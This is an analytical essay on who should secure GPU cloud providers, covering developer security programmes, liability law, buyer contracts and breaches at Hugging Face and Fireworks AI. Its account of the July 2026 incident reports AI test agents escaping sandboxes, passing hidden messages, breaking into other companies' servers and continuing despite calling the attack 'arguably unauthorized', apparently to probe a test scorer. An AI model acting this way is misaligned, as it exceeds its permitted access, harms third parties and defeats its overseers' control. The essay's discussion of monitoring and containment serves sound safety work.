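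A developer may also hesitate to help a company that competes with it. Crusoe is building OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Texas. *Crusoe launches cloud product to take on hyperscalers* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Crusoe launched a cloud service on which customers can run their customised models instead of buying from a company like OpenAI. Albergotti thinks the market is growing fast enough for both, but by helping to secure Crusoe's service, OpenAI would be improving a product that some customers might choose over its own.

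Finally, an attack on one cloud could harm people everywhere. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September 2026 that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm of misaligned agents could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked computers). He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. If he is even partly right, somebody should protect the clusters that their owners and tenants neglect. But this risk is as much a reason for governments, hyperscalers and chip makers to act as it is for AI developers. It strengthens the developers' duty mainly because their own agents might be the attackers.

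OpenAI also can't easily say that defending infrastructure is somebody else's job, because it uses the need for such defence to justify its main business. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls the need for defences against other AI the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes. Pachocki writes that securing infrastructure and stopping rogue agents will be "a primary focus" of what OpenAI does with its models, but that this must not become an excuse for recklessness.

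### What developers could offer

Sutskever probably had in mind access to a cyber-capable model. Providing it need not cost the developer much, because the user can pay. Anthropic charges participants in its programme $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. At those prices, a review that reads 200 million tokens of code and settings and writes 20 million would cost $7,500. Nebius had revenue of $582 million in the second quarter of 2026, so it could afford many such reviews.

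A large neocloud therefore needs permission to use a model that can break into computer systems more than it needs a discount. The developer has to check who is asking and whether they own the systems they want to test, and it has to trust them to keep the account secure. A provider that gave its test customer a key to every tenant's records might be just as careless with its login for such a model.

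Free usage would help smaller providers more, such as brokers with a few servers. It also costs developers less than the credits' face value, because they pay only to run the model, which presumably costs less than the list price. The $100 million in credits that Anthropic has offered to all participants in its programme is less than a thousandth of what it has agreed to pay those three neoclouds.

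Loaned engineers would be closer to what the audited providers lacked. OpenAI has done something similar for water companies. After attacks on American water systems, it offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free usage, plus model access and technical assistance. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), the states' and utilities' teams reviewed code and settings, wrote patches and confirmed the fixes without interrupting the water supply. Neoclouds also struggle to make repairs without stopping the service.

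The main drawback of lending engineers is that they are already in short supply. A loaned engineer would also need access to the provider's internal systems, which is awkward when the engineer works for one of its customers. A neocloud that let Anthropic's staff into its control plane would have to justify that to any other AI developer that trained models there. Strict limits on access would help, or the developer could pay an independent security firm to do the work.

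Security testing can be as quick as a version check with SemiAnalysis's free tool, which takes a few minutes. The full tests, which also cover performance and reliability, take several days per cluster.

A developer could start with the machines it already rents. Nanos and colleagues found both InfiniBand faults with a standard set of diagnostic programs, which one provider had already installed on the machine where customers log in. OpenAI or Anthropic could run the same checks on the day it receives a cluster, though its engineers should ask the provider before investigating further.

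Sharing warnings about attacks costs little, but it requires staff who answer at any hour and lawyers who will let a company admit something embarrassing. The Hugging Face attack shows how late a warning can arrive. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on July 13 and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on July 19, traced it to its own agents and then notified Hugging Face, which had already cancelled the stolen credentials. A neocloud with weaker monitoring than Hugging Face's might have depended on that warning.

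Developers could also put money into a common fund to pay for audits or reward outsiders who report flaws. This would avoid having one developer's engineers inspecting a rival's machines. But someone independent would have to choose the recipients, and a small fund would pay for little work. OpenAI's cybersecurity grant programme had $1 million to give in increments of $10,000, enough for at most a hundred grants across all of cybersecurity. OpenAI later committed $10 million in credits through the programme. It names Socket and Semgrep, which work on software supply chain security, and the research firms Calif and Trail of Bits as the first recipients.

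### Glasswing, Daybreak and the open letter

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, describing its aim as securing "the world's most critical software". The project gives selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, for defensive work only, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026). Besides the $100 million in usage credits, Anthropic has promised $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

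The launch partners besides Anthropic are Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software infrastructure. It did not name them in its launch announcement.

OpenAI introduced Daybreak in May 2026 and later divided it into two tiers, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*. Daybreak Blue lets verified defenders use OpenAI's mainline models for common security work, while Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive work. By early September, 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval, including security companies, defence organisations and police forces.

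On September 3 OpenAI launched Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support, starting in the United States. The money is credit for OpenAI's own products, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*, and OpenAI wants recipients to use it within six months.

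Water companies, electricity grids, state and local governments, small banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers have priority, along with "other organizations with limited security resources". A small neocloud might qualify under that last category, but CoreWeave could not credibly claim to be short of money. Applying guarantees neither funding nor access, according to OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*. Some users also get only a partial subsidy. OpenAI says verified American government bodies pay half price for Blue and the standard commercial price for Red.

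The week before, OpenAI had published an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which more than 150 organisations support. The signatories ask every organisation to fix its most dangerous weaknesses, security companies to make AI tools easy to use, and governments to pay for defence where essential services can't. They ask AI developers to provide model access, "significant funding", training and hands-on support, especially to critical infrastructure operators with small budgets. They also want developers to make sure that people can trace AI agents and hold somebody accountable for them.

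According to the news report *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, the request to developers includes access to their most capable response models during major incidents. Hugging Face could have used such access in July. In the letter on OpenAI's website, the request is only for "responsible model access", which is vaguer.

Nanos and colleagues called the letter full of "self-help clichés" and noted that the most vocal people in the debate have something to sell. Their complaint about the tone is fair, though the letter does contain specific requests. Its bigger weakness is that it sets no deadlines or amounts, so nobody could tell whether a signatory had kept its word.

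Neoclouds are largely missing from these efforts. Neither the open letter nor OpenAI's list of priorities mentions GPU clouds. Asianet Newsable names four of the letter's signatories, none of them a neocloud, but well over a hundred others signed. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out GPUs and belong to Glasswing, but no neocloud is among its named partners. There is no public evidence that a neocloud belongs to Glasswing or Daybreak, or that Anthropic or OpenAI offered one access, though one could be among Glasswing's unnamed participants or Daybreak's 2,000 approved organisations.

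If neoclouds really aren't included, the three largest hyperscalers have early access to a powerful security tool that their smaller and apparently weaker competitors lack. Anthropic could easily fix this by offering the same access to the neoclouds it rents from.

Neoclouds should benefit indirectly from Glasswing. Its members include Nvidia, which makes much of the software on their clusters; the Linux Foundation, which supports the operating system underneath; and CrowdStrike, which works with CoreWeave and Nebius. Anthropic has also promised to share what it learns with the whole industry. But better patches from Nvidia protect a cluster only if its owner installs them.

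### Do customers ever secure their suppliers?

AI developers are customers of neoclouds, but they also make models that might break into them. A sceptic could object that no other industry expects customers to help secure their suppliers. Airlines don't pay to guard the factories that build their planes, and neoclouds have billions in revenue with which to pay for their own security. This is a reasonable objection to free help for a company like CoreWeave, but it overlooks the risk from developers' own models, which has no equivalent in the airline example.

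Customers also pay for their suppliers' security in at least one part of the software industry. Companies build products on open-source programs that other people maintain, often for little or no pay, and some contribute to shared funds that pay for finding and fixing flaws in those programs. One such fund, the Open Source Security Foundation's Alpha-Omega, received $2.5 million of Anthropic's Glasswing donations, according to the technology website Tech Jacks Solutions.

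Open-source maintainers give their work away, however, so they have no sales revenue to pay for security, and the companies that contribute to Alpha-Omega cover that cost. A neocloud can cover it by raising its prices. Alpha-Omega is therefore a good model for securing the free software that all neoclouds run, such as Kubernetes, but a poor one for paying a neocloud to correct its own network keys.

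JPMorganChase's role in Glasswing is a closer parallel in one respect, because the bank relies on software from other partners and is working with them to look for flaws. It doesn't appear to be taking over any supplier's duties.

Warning centres are another precedent. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or MS-ISAC, warns thousands of American public bodies, including utilities, hospitals, schools and police forces, about attacks in real time and helps them respond. OpenAI is running a pilot with it that combines access to Daybreak with training for water systems and other public services. The members mostly help one another rather than their suppliers, but the arrangement would suit neoclouds because they use much the same chips and software and so tend to have the same security flaws.

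A similar centre for GPU clouds could include the AI developers, who might be the first to know that an agent had escaped. Some developers and neoclouds may need persuading to join, because developers would have to report an escape before they understood what had happened, and neoclouds would have to tell competitors about their own break-ins.

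## The case that AI developers must first contain their own agents

A warning centre is useful only once an agent has escaped. A stricter view is that a developer whose agents break into other companies should prevent the break-ins, and pay for any damage it fails to prevent, before anyone asks the victims to strengthen their own security.

The developer is well placed to contain its agents because it knows which models it is testing, what they can do and when a test starts. Hugging Face knew none of this in July 2026, and it gained nothing from the test that led OpenAI's agents into its systems.

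### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards, because the test can't measure a model's full ability if the model refuses dangerous requests. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that did most of the damage. They worked in sandboxes, closed environments with no direct route to the internet, but they could fetch software from Artifactory, an internal OpenAI software store that was connected to the internet.

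The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Agents in a training run start leaving each other messages in Artifactory | Nobody until about May 26 |
| May 26 | Agents get onto the internet without permission | An OpenAI team sees some of it |
| June 26–27 | Agents gain administrator rights over Artifactory and probe the research network | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
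| July 4–7 | Artifactory crashes, and OpenAI rebuilds it and restarts its security tests | Responders find the break-in, but their leaders do not know about the messages |
| July 8–10 | Agents get back onto the internet and find 14 Hugging Face users' access tokens in a public dataset | OpenAI does not notice |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and stops it |
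| July 16–17 | Hugging Face discloses the attack, and OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data are safe | Neither company knows whose agents they were |
| July 19–20 | Agents break further into OpenAI's own systems | An alert leads OpenAI to the connection, and it tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI admits its part publicly | The public |

OpenAI found out that its agents had attacked Hugging Face because they were attacking OpenAI too. Investigators following up a July 19 alert about OpenAI's own research systems came across Hugging Face credentials. If the agents had left OpenAI's network alone that week, Hugging Face might have waited longer to learn who was responsible. It might also have identified OpenAI without help, since its investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

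OpenAI let three outsiders examine the agents' behaviour. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

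Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that could not be solved as set. They had already worked out how to generate the codes that counted as correct answers, but they assumed the scorer would also check how they got the codes. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

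The agents ran their own commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face, took passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected to ExploitGym and a similar test, CyberGym. Most of the burden was therefore the clean-up, for which Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists.

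The agents also took over a customer's application at Modal, a cloud company that hosts AI workloads, and used it as a base for the attack. Modal says that neither its platform nor the isolation between its customers was breached.

### What OpenAI had failed to do

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several warnings. The clearest came on June 27, two weeks before the breach. On-call staff had traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and knew that its agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into the rest of the network. They could have stopped the run, and OpenAI would have lost some test results. Eight days later, another team investigated the Artifactory crash. The people in charge did not know about the message board, so they treated the incident as an ordinary security problem and closed the holes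 they could see. The tests restarted on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

When OpenAI left the problem alone in May, it was still training the research model, and some agents earned rewards for getting around restrictions. OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that these rewards may have made the model more inclined to do the same during its security tests. If so, OpenAI had spent weeks training the model in the behaviour that its sandboxes were supposed to contain.

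OpenAI also wasn't monitoring the agents' written reasoning. It had software that scans such reasoning for signs of misconduct, but used it mostly on models that write code for its own staff. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Some of the agents' notes clearly showed misconduct. One agent described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and continued with it.

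Some of the other failures resemble those in the neocloud audit. Many research jobs shared one Artifactory password. On July 19 the agents took control of an OpenAI machine by exploiting a published Linux flaw that nobody had patched on it. OpenAI calls the flaw recent, so leaving it unpatched was less embarrassing than running two-year-old software, but it was the same kind of mistake.

Nearly all of this comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company, were unpaid apart from free use of its models, and read transcripts from about 1,300 agents. Their remit did not include OpenAI's handling of the warnings or the earlier incidents during training. The company could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say the report tells readers about any important removals. Their work is good evidence of what the agents did, but the public has only OpenAI's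 account of which managers knew what in June.

### What Hugging Face lacked

Hugging Face had weaknesses too. Its dataset-processing service would run code hidden in a dataset uploaded by a stranger. *The agent was cheating on a test*, by Anzenna, a company that sells security software, reviews each protection. An internal database had a fixed password that the agents could read from a program they had already taken over, and that program could also obtain its server's cloud credentials. Other protections worked. The limits on those credentials stopped the agents from changing anything in the cloud account, and the main database accepted connections only from approved places.

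The agents did much of their work over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists among its improvements an alert that reaches a member of staff within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that the old one did not. The company has also tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters. The agents first got in through access tokens that some Hugging Face users had left where anyone could find them.

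A criminal could have exploited these faults. But Hugging Face detected the attack with its own AI-assisted monitoring and ended it a little over two days after the agents first stole production credentials. OpenAI didn't notice that something was badly wrong until July 19, though it owned the agents, had their logs and had received its first warnings in May. A neutral judge would probably find both companies careless, and OpenAI much more so.

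### Basic precautions or an unsolved problem

Many security specialists saw nothing new in the methods. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls the techniques "mundane", because human attackers have long combined leaked passwords with unknown flaws. The attack was novel because no person directed it. On this view, the useful lessons are about containment and good record-keeping, and OpenAI should have applied them to its test environment, as any careful company would.

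AI as Normal Technology accepts most of this. It distinguishes alignment, which means changing a model to make it less likely to do harm, from control, which means putting barriers and monitoring around it. It argues that OpenAI did not use known control methods that would have prevented the incident, and that the next dollar would do more good if spent on control than on alignment. It had expected AI companies to take such precautions without prompting, and now admits that it was too confident.

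They disagree with the security specialists about the future. They argue that more capable agents will defeat today's barriers, so control needs research as well as diligence. They also want standards for how AI companies are organised, because a good tool doesn't help if the person on call ignores it. The events of June 27 support this second point, because OpenAI's monitoring worked but the staff who received the alert made the wrong decision.

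OpenAI's experiments also support spending on control. When it gave its models the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial products, their tendency to attack systems outside a test fell by a factor of more than 100 in some trials. The experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI had the most to gain from the result. Even a hundredfold reduction could still leave some attacks when a developer launches tens of thousands of agents, as OpenAI did on July 8.

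Some researchers doubt that better barriers will be enough. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), AI labs can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside test environments, and security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. This may well be true of future models, but it does little to excuse OpenAI, which could have prevented this incident by acting on its own alerts.

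Other AI companies have had similar incidents. Anthropic went through its records after the OpenAI news broke and found that three of its models had entered the systems of three organisations during misconfigured security tests. According to Delinea's *Every credential was a read*, they used methods as basic as guessing weak passwords. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents routinely and let independent researchers investigate the worst. This would also help victims, since the three organisations in Anthropic's case presumably didn't know about the break-ins and so could not complain.

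### Making developers pay

*AI as Normal Technology* calls on lawmakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. At present, a victim would have to rely mostly on laws that predate AI agents.

Criminal law is poorly suited to this kind of incident. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, requires intent, and no one at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face, as Mondaq's *When AI becomes the hacker* points out. Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the act and compares the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, an experimental program that spread across the early internet, but Robert Morris released his worm on purpose. English law has the same difficulty. *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that the Computer Misuse Act 1990 may not cover a company that carelessly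 or recklessly releases a system capable of hacking.

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as saying "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent". That statement would help OpenAI little against a civil claim for negligence, which does not require intent. Hugging Face would still have to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, that OpenAI was careless, and that the carelessness caused a loss the law compensates.

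American courts often judge carelessness with a formula named after the judge Learned Hand. A company is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that letting the June test continue carried a 5% risk of a break-in costing $20 million. The expected loss is then $1 million, so OpenAI should have stopped the test if stopping it cost less than that. The real figures are unknown, but pausing one test is cheap for a company of OpenAI's size, and the evidence that its agents were already breaking through internal barriers had raised P.

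One of OpenAI's teams had seen agents on the internet in May, which weakens any reply that nobody foresaw an attack on another company. OpenAI could also argue that the industry had no settled standard for containing agents. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks courts would probably make victims prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). The article describes negligence as harder to prove while such standards are still forming. Calo still expects negligence claims to push companies towards better controls, as they have in computer security.

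Causation would be fairly easy to prove here, because OpenAI has admitted that its agents did it. Recovering the loss could be harder, because American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial harm in negligence cases, and a bill for forensic specialists may count as such harm. In most states a court can also reduce an award if the victim was careless, so the fixed database password could lower Hugging Face's award. A neocloud would therefore have a reason to patch its servers even under a rule that favours victims.

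Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took every sensible precaution, so the victim would not have to argue that it was careless. American courts usually apply this rule to defective products, as *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains, and anyone a product injures can sue any company in its supply chain. For a flawed design, though, some courts ask whether the maker acted reasonably, so the victim would still face much of the same argument as in a negligence case.

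Product law fits the research model badly because OpenAI never sold it or intended to. A European directive that applies from December 2026 will make it easier to claim compensation for defective commercial AI software, but it may not cover a prototype that escapes from a laboratory, because the prototype was not for sale either. A liability rule that covers only products on sale would therefore miss internal agents, which may well be the most dangerous ones.

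Other proposals avoid the question of whether an agent is a product. In an essay quoted by Pixel Envy's *A.I. and Liability*, Schneier argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, much like human staff. The essay *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* would treat the July attack as though OpenAI itself had hacked Hugging Face. Where the law requires intent, a court would look for it in the AI's behaviour. The essay argues that full responsibility will lead a company to invest in reducing harm, rather than in procedures it could point to to escape liability.

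That argument is strong for developers' internal tests, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence and an outsider who must prove carelessness depends on what it chooses to disclose. A softer remedy is to let courts infer fault from the event itself. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that a court can do this without examining the software when a driverless car runs a red light. An agent that leaves a closed test and enters a stranger's servers seems similar.

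But a developer that is strictly liable for every escape might run fewer tests like ExploitGym, which OpenAI was using to find out how dangerous its models were. The developer might also disclose less when something goes wrong. OpenAI's report contains most of the evidence that a plaintiff would want, and its lawyers will consider that before the company publishes another. Regulators could require the tests, and a duty to report escapes would help with disclosure.

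Calo thinks American courts are unlikely to adopt strict liability if they regard AI as socially useful, so legislators would have to act. California, New York and Rhode Island are moving towards making an AI's maker liable whenever a human would be liable for the same act, according to ZURB's *Your Agent Hacked a Company. Now Who Pays?*, a brief summary from a design company. An article in Lawfare argues that negligence and product law need only targeted changes, not a wholly new regime. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident, so parts of its account may yet be checked independently.

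Liability works best for medium-sized harms. OpenAI could easily pay Hugging Face's clean-up costs, so having to pay them is a weak deterrent, and no developer could pay for the hundreds of billions of dollars of damage that Amodei fears.

### Attackers that developers cannot contain

An obvious objection is that criminals and governments do not run their agents in OpenAI's sandboxes. Bricklayer's *Inside the first multi-agent AI-orchestrated cyberattack* recounts Anthropic's description of a state-backed group that used the company's Claude Code software to carry out much of a hacking campaign, including finding flaws and stealing passwords. In May 2026 the security company Sysdig recorded an intrusion that it calls "AI-agent-led". According to Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real*, the attacker entered through a flaw with a CVE number and copied a database in under an hour. Both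 accounts come from companies that sell defences, but they support the objection even if they are somewhat exaggerated.

A developer can at least watch for misuse of a model it runs itself, but not of copies that others run once it has published the weights. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon. That prediction serves its interests, because its own lapse looks smaller if everyone will soon face such attacks. Still, its critics at AI as Normal Technology agree that neither alignment nor control helps against malicious users.

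Hugging Face's first statement shows why a defender can't wait for the developers. On July 16 the company did not know whether the attacker was using a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an open-weight one, and it had to fix the same vulnerabilities in either case. A neocloud that has left a default partition on must likewise fix it whichever kind of model an attacker might use.

The reply proves that containment is not enough, but developers must still put it first. They usually have the most capable agents months before anyone else, and can run far more of them than most criminals could afford. During those months, a developer's test environment may be the most likely source of an attack that an ordinary neocloud could not stop. Better containment also gives neoclouds time to repair their clusters before other attackers have equally capable agents.

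### Whether the two duties compete

Containing AI agents and securing GPU clouds mostly draw on different budgets. OpenAI has delayed training runs, locked away the research model's weights and devoted much more computing power to monitoring its agents' reasoning. None of this takes money from CoreWeave or Lambda, which can pay for their own patching from customer revenue. Developers would have to choose between containment and helping providers only where they give that help for free, and usage credits cost them little.

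Skilled people are harder to find. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes, at any hour, which requires engineers who understand both security and AI. These are the engineers whose help a neocloud would most want. Outside firms face the same competing demands. CrowdStrike, which works with CoreWeave and Nebius, also helped OpenAI investigate the July incident.

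Some of the work serves both purposes, however. OpenAI now runs risky code inside virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, which is close to what SemiAnalysis recommends for neoclouds. OpenAI itself was renting some of the infrastructure its agents attacked. On July 19, the agents gained administrator rights over a managed Kubernetes cluster in the cloud and opened routes from it to the internet. When a developer tests a dangerous model on rented machines, the provider's barriers are part of the containment.

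The conflict remains for clusters that the developer does not use. A developer short of security engineers can instead offer model access to the neoclouds that run these clusters, since that takes much less of its staff's time.

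## The case for leaving security to customers and contracts

On the market view, customers should decide how much security they want when they rent computing power. Those who care about security can demand it, pay for it and leave providers that lack it. Providers that want their business will then improve security without a new law or help from AI developers.

The view is attractive because customers need different things. A bank that puts its records on a cluster should pay for strong isolation, while a student who tries out an open-weight model for a weekend can sensibly pick the cheapest machine. A single standard for every cluster would make the student pay for the bank's protection. (This leaves out the strangers whom an intruder could attack from the student's machine.)

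This works only if customers can tell a secure provider from a careless one, preferably before they sign, and have a better provider to move to.

### What a buyer can ask for

Customers can protect themselves most directly by giving the provider as little access as possible. A bare-metal customer can install its own operating system, encrypt the drives with keys that only it holds, and limit the provider's staff to read-only access. But it then has to employ engineers who can run and update everything on the machines, which a small company may not be able to afford.

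A contract can cover the parts of security that the customer doesn't control. It can require the provider to install critical updates within a set number of days, rebuild servers between tenants, report a break-in within hours, name its own suppliers and let the customer's testers examine the cluster. It can also let the customer leave without penalty after a serious breach. But how well these promises protect the customer depends on the damages the provider must pay for breaking them, and many of the neoclouds in Omdia's study minimise their liability. A customer renting a few servers will usually have to accept the provider's standard terms.

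Few buyers have time to inspect a provider themselves, so most rely on audit reports and certificates. The auditor for a SOC 2 Type 2 report, the stronger kind of SOC 2 report, checks whether staff followed the company's security controls over a period, usually three to twelve months. An ISO 27001 certificate shows that a company has a working system for identifying and managing its security risks.

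Neither requires anyone to attack the cluster, for example by renting two machines and trying to break into one from the other. The company also chooses which products and sites the audit covers, so a buyer should check that the cluster it plans to use is included.

A SOC 2 report can also describe the services a company's supplier provides but exclude the supplier's controls, which auditors call the carve-out method. An inference provider's report could therefore show that the provider rents its servers from another company, but not how well that company protects them. A Type 2 report is still worth reading, especially the auditor's list of controls that failed.

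Public ratings such as ClusterMAX fill some of the gap, because the testers inspect the clusters from the inside. But security is only one part of the rating, so a buyer can't tell how secure a provider is from its tier. Since SemiAnalysis didn't name the providers with the worst faults, a buyer choosing a neocloud in September 2026 knew that some providers had had serious faults, but not which ones. The buyer would probably learn more by renting a machine for an hour and running SemiAnalysis's free version check on it.

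A buyer can also insure itself against a break-in at a supplier. Insurers see claims from many customers, so in principle they could discipline careless providers by charging those providers' customers more. But they probably have little information beyond what the buyer has, mainly questionnaires and the same certificates. Insurers also dislike losses that hit many policyholders at once, and a flaw in software that every neocloud runs could cause such losses.

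Finally, encryption can hide a customer's data from the provider itself. Ordinary encryption protects files in storage or in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to work on them, and whoever controls the machine can read them then. Confidential computing closes much of this gap by having the processor and GPU run the customer's program in a protected area that the provider's software can't read. Before sending anything secret, the customer gets a signed report from the hardware of the software it has started, and checks the signature with the chip maker. If the report is in order, the customer sends a key to the protected area, where it unlocks the customer's model weights or data.

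The customer must still trust the chip maker, and the protection is weaker against someone who can physically tamper with the server. It also doesn't stop an intruder who logs in with a valid password, because the system treats that person as the customer.

### How the biggest buyers choose

The largest buyers, the big AI developers, behave much as the market view predicts. They insist on strict security terms for their bare-metal clusters, and their security chiefs join the negotiations. A neocloud bidding for a contract worth tens of billions of dollars has a strong incentive to agree.

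Databricks is another strong buyer that vets neoclouds. It runs its customers' data and AI work on rented computers, so it first asks what stops one customer on shared hardware from getting at another's data. Patrick Wendell, who vetted neoclouds for Databricks, said in November 2026 that only one of those he had looked at had safeguards good enough to consider for its customers, according to Asianet Newsable. He added that some "top" neoclouds also didn't understand the basics of physical data-centre security.

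The neocloud Nebius told its shareholders the same month that Databricks had chosen it for AI research and development after "a rigorous evaluation". Neither company has said whether Nebius is the neocloud that passed Wendell's test, which concerned customers' work rather than Databricks' own research. A buyer may reasonably set a lower security standard for its own experiments than for other people's data.

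Wendell's account partly supports the market view, because he asked hard questions, got bad answers and took his customers' work elsewhere. But the neoclouds he rejected were "top" ones, so they had evidently grown large by selling to buyers who didn't ask or didn't mind. He also didn't name them, so the next buyer has to repeat his work. And a buyer with only one acceptable supplier has little power to negotiate the price.

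Investors don't seem to have minded the security warnings much. *Databricks Founder Exposes Security Weaknesses At Major Neoclouds* (Prior, 2026) calls Wendell's remarks "a pointed warning from inside the industry". Yet CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN each rose by 20% or more that Monday, because Jensen Huang had returned as chief executive of Nvidia, which helps to finance them. After Sutskever's warning in September, their shares had slipped by 1.3% to 1.5% in overnight trading, Asianet Newsable reported. Share prices move for many reasons, so this is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that investors penalize neoclouds for a reputation for poor security.

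Buyers have also had plenty of time to press for better isolation. At the Black Hat security conference in 2024, researchers from Wiz described how they had broken into the AI platforms Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core. They uploaded malicious models, escaped from their containers and reached other customers' models and datasets. Wiz's co-founder Ami Luttwak said that containers were not "a secure enough barrier between tenants", according to TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024). All three companies fixed the problems, but two years later SemiAnalysis's testers were still escaping from containers at several GPU clouds.

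### The break-ins at Fireworks AI

The market view faced a harder test in the autumn of 2026. Fireworks AI is an inference provider that runs open-weight models for other companies and helps them train their own. In July it raised $1.5 billion at a valuation of $17.5 billion and named Uber and Shopify as customers (Fireworks, 2026). The productivity app Notion and SpaceX's AI coding tool, Cursor, were also customers. These large technology companies have their own security staff, so they should be among the buyers best able to protect themselves.

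Attackers broke into Fireworks twice in October, and some press accounts treat the two incidents as one. The Russian business site Инк traces the losses at Uber, Notion and Cursor to an October 23 hack of an outside cloud provider that Fireworks used. But Fireworks told Uber on October 9 that hackers had got into its account, according to the notice Uber filed in California, which Gil describes in *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers’ Data Through an AI Startup*. Uber's loss must therefore have come from the earlier break-in.

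| Where attackers got in | Who had to secure it | Who noticed | Who told whom | Who bore the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks' customer accounts, early October | Fireworks | Fireworks, on October 6 | Fireworks told Uber on October 9, and Uber filed notices with several states in November | Uber and thousands of its drivers |
| Outside cloud provider, October 23 | The cloud provider | Unknown | Unknown | Fireworks and its customers |
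| Fireworks' development machines, October 23–24 | Fireworks, with the cloud provider responsible for the infrastructure underneath | Fireworks, the same day | Fireworks told Notion on November 2, and Notion told its customers from November 9 | Notion and users in under 1% of its workspaces |
| Cursor's shared storage and extension marketplace, October | Fireworks for the key it held, Cursor for everything the key opened | Cursor | Cursor told users on October 30 and published a full report on November 13 | Cursor and up to 5,000 of its users |

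The attackers in the early October break-in used a Fireworks employee's credentials, according to Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* (2026). Fireworks first said the attackers had reached only environment variables, the settings where programs keep passwords and keys, for a limited number of accounts. It reported no evidence of access to datasets or personal information. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* reports that Fireworks later said the attackers had also reached account and billing information for some customers and, for a limited set of accounts, datasets and unfinished models.

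Uber knew by October 13 that the hackers had accessed its drivers' personal information. Yet Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) was still reporting a version of Fireworks' original reassurance on November 7. Another customer who relied on the public bulletin in the meantime would probably have thought the incident less serious than Uber knew it to be.

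Fireworks warned Uber within three days, and Uber cut its data connections at once. Drivers waited longer to be told, and Uber's California notice is dated November 10. State filings showed 7,870 people affected in Massachusetts, South Carolina and Rhode Island alone, and Инк later put the total at nearly 150,000. Uber is offering the people affected free credit monitoring if they sign up within 90 days.

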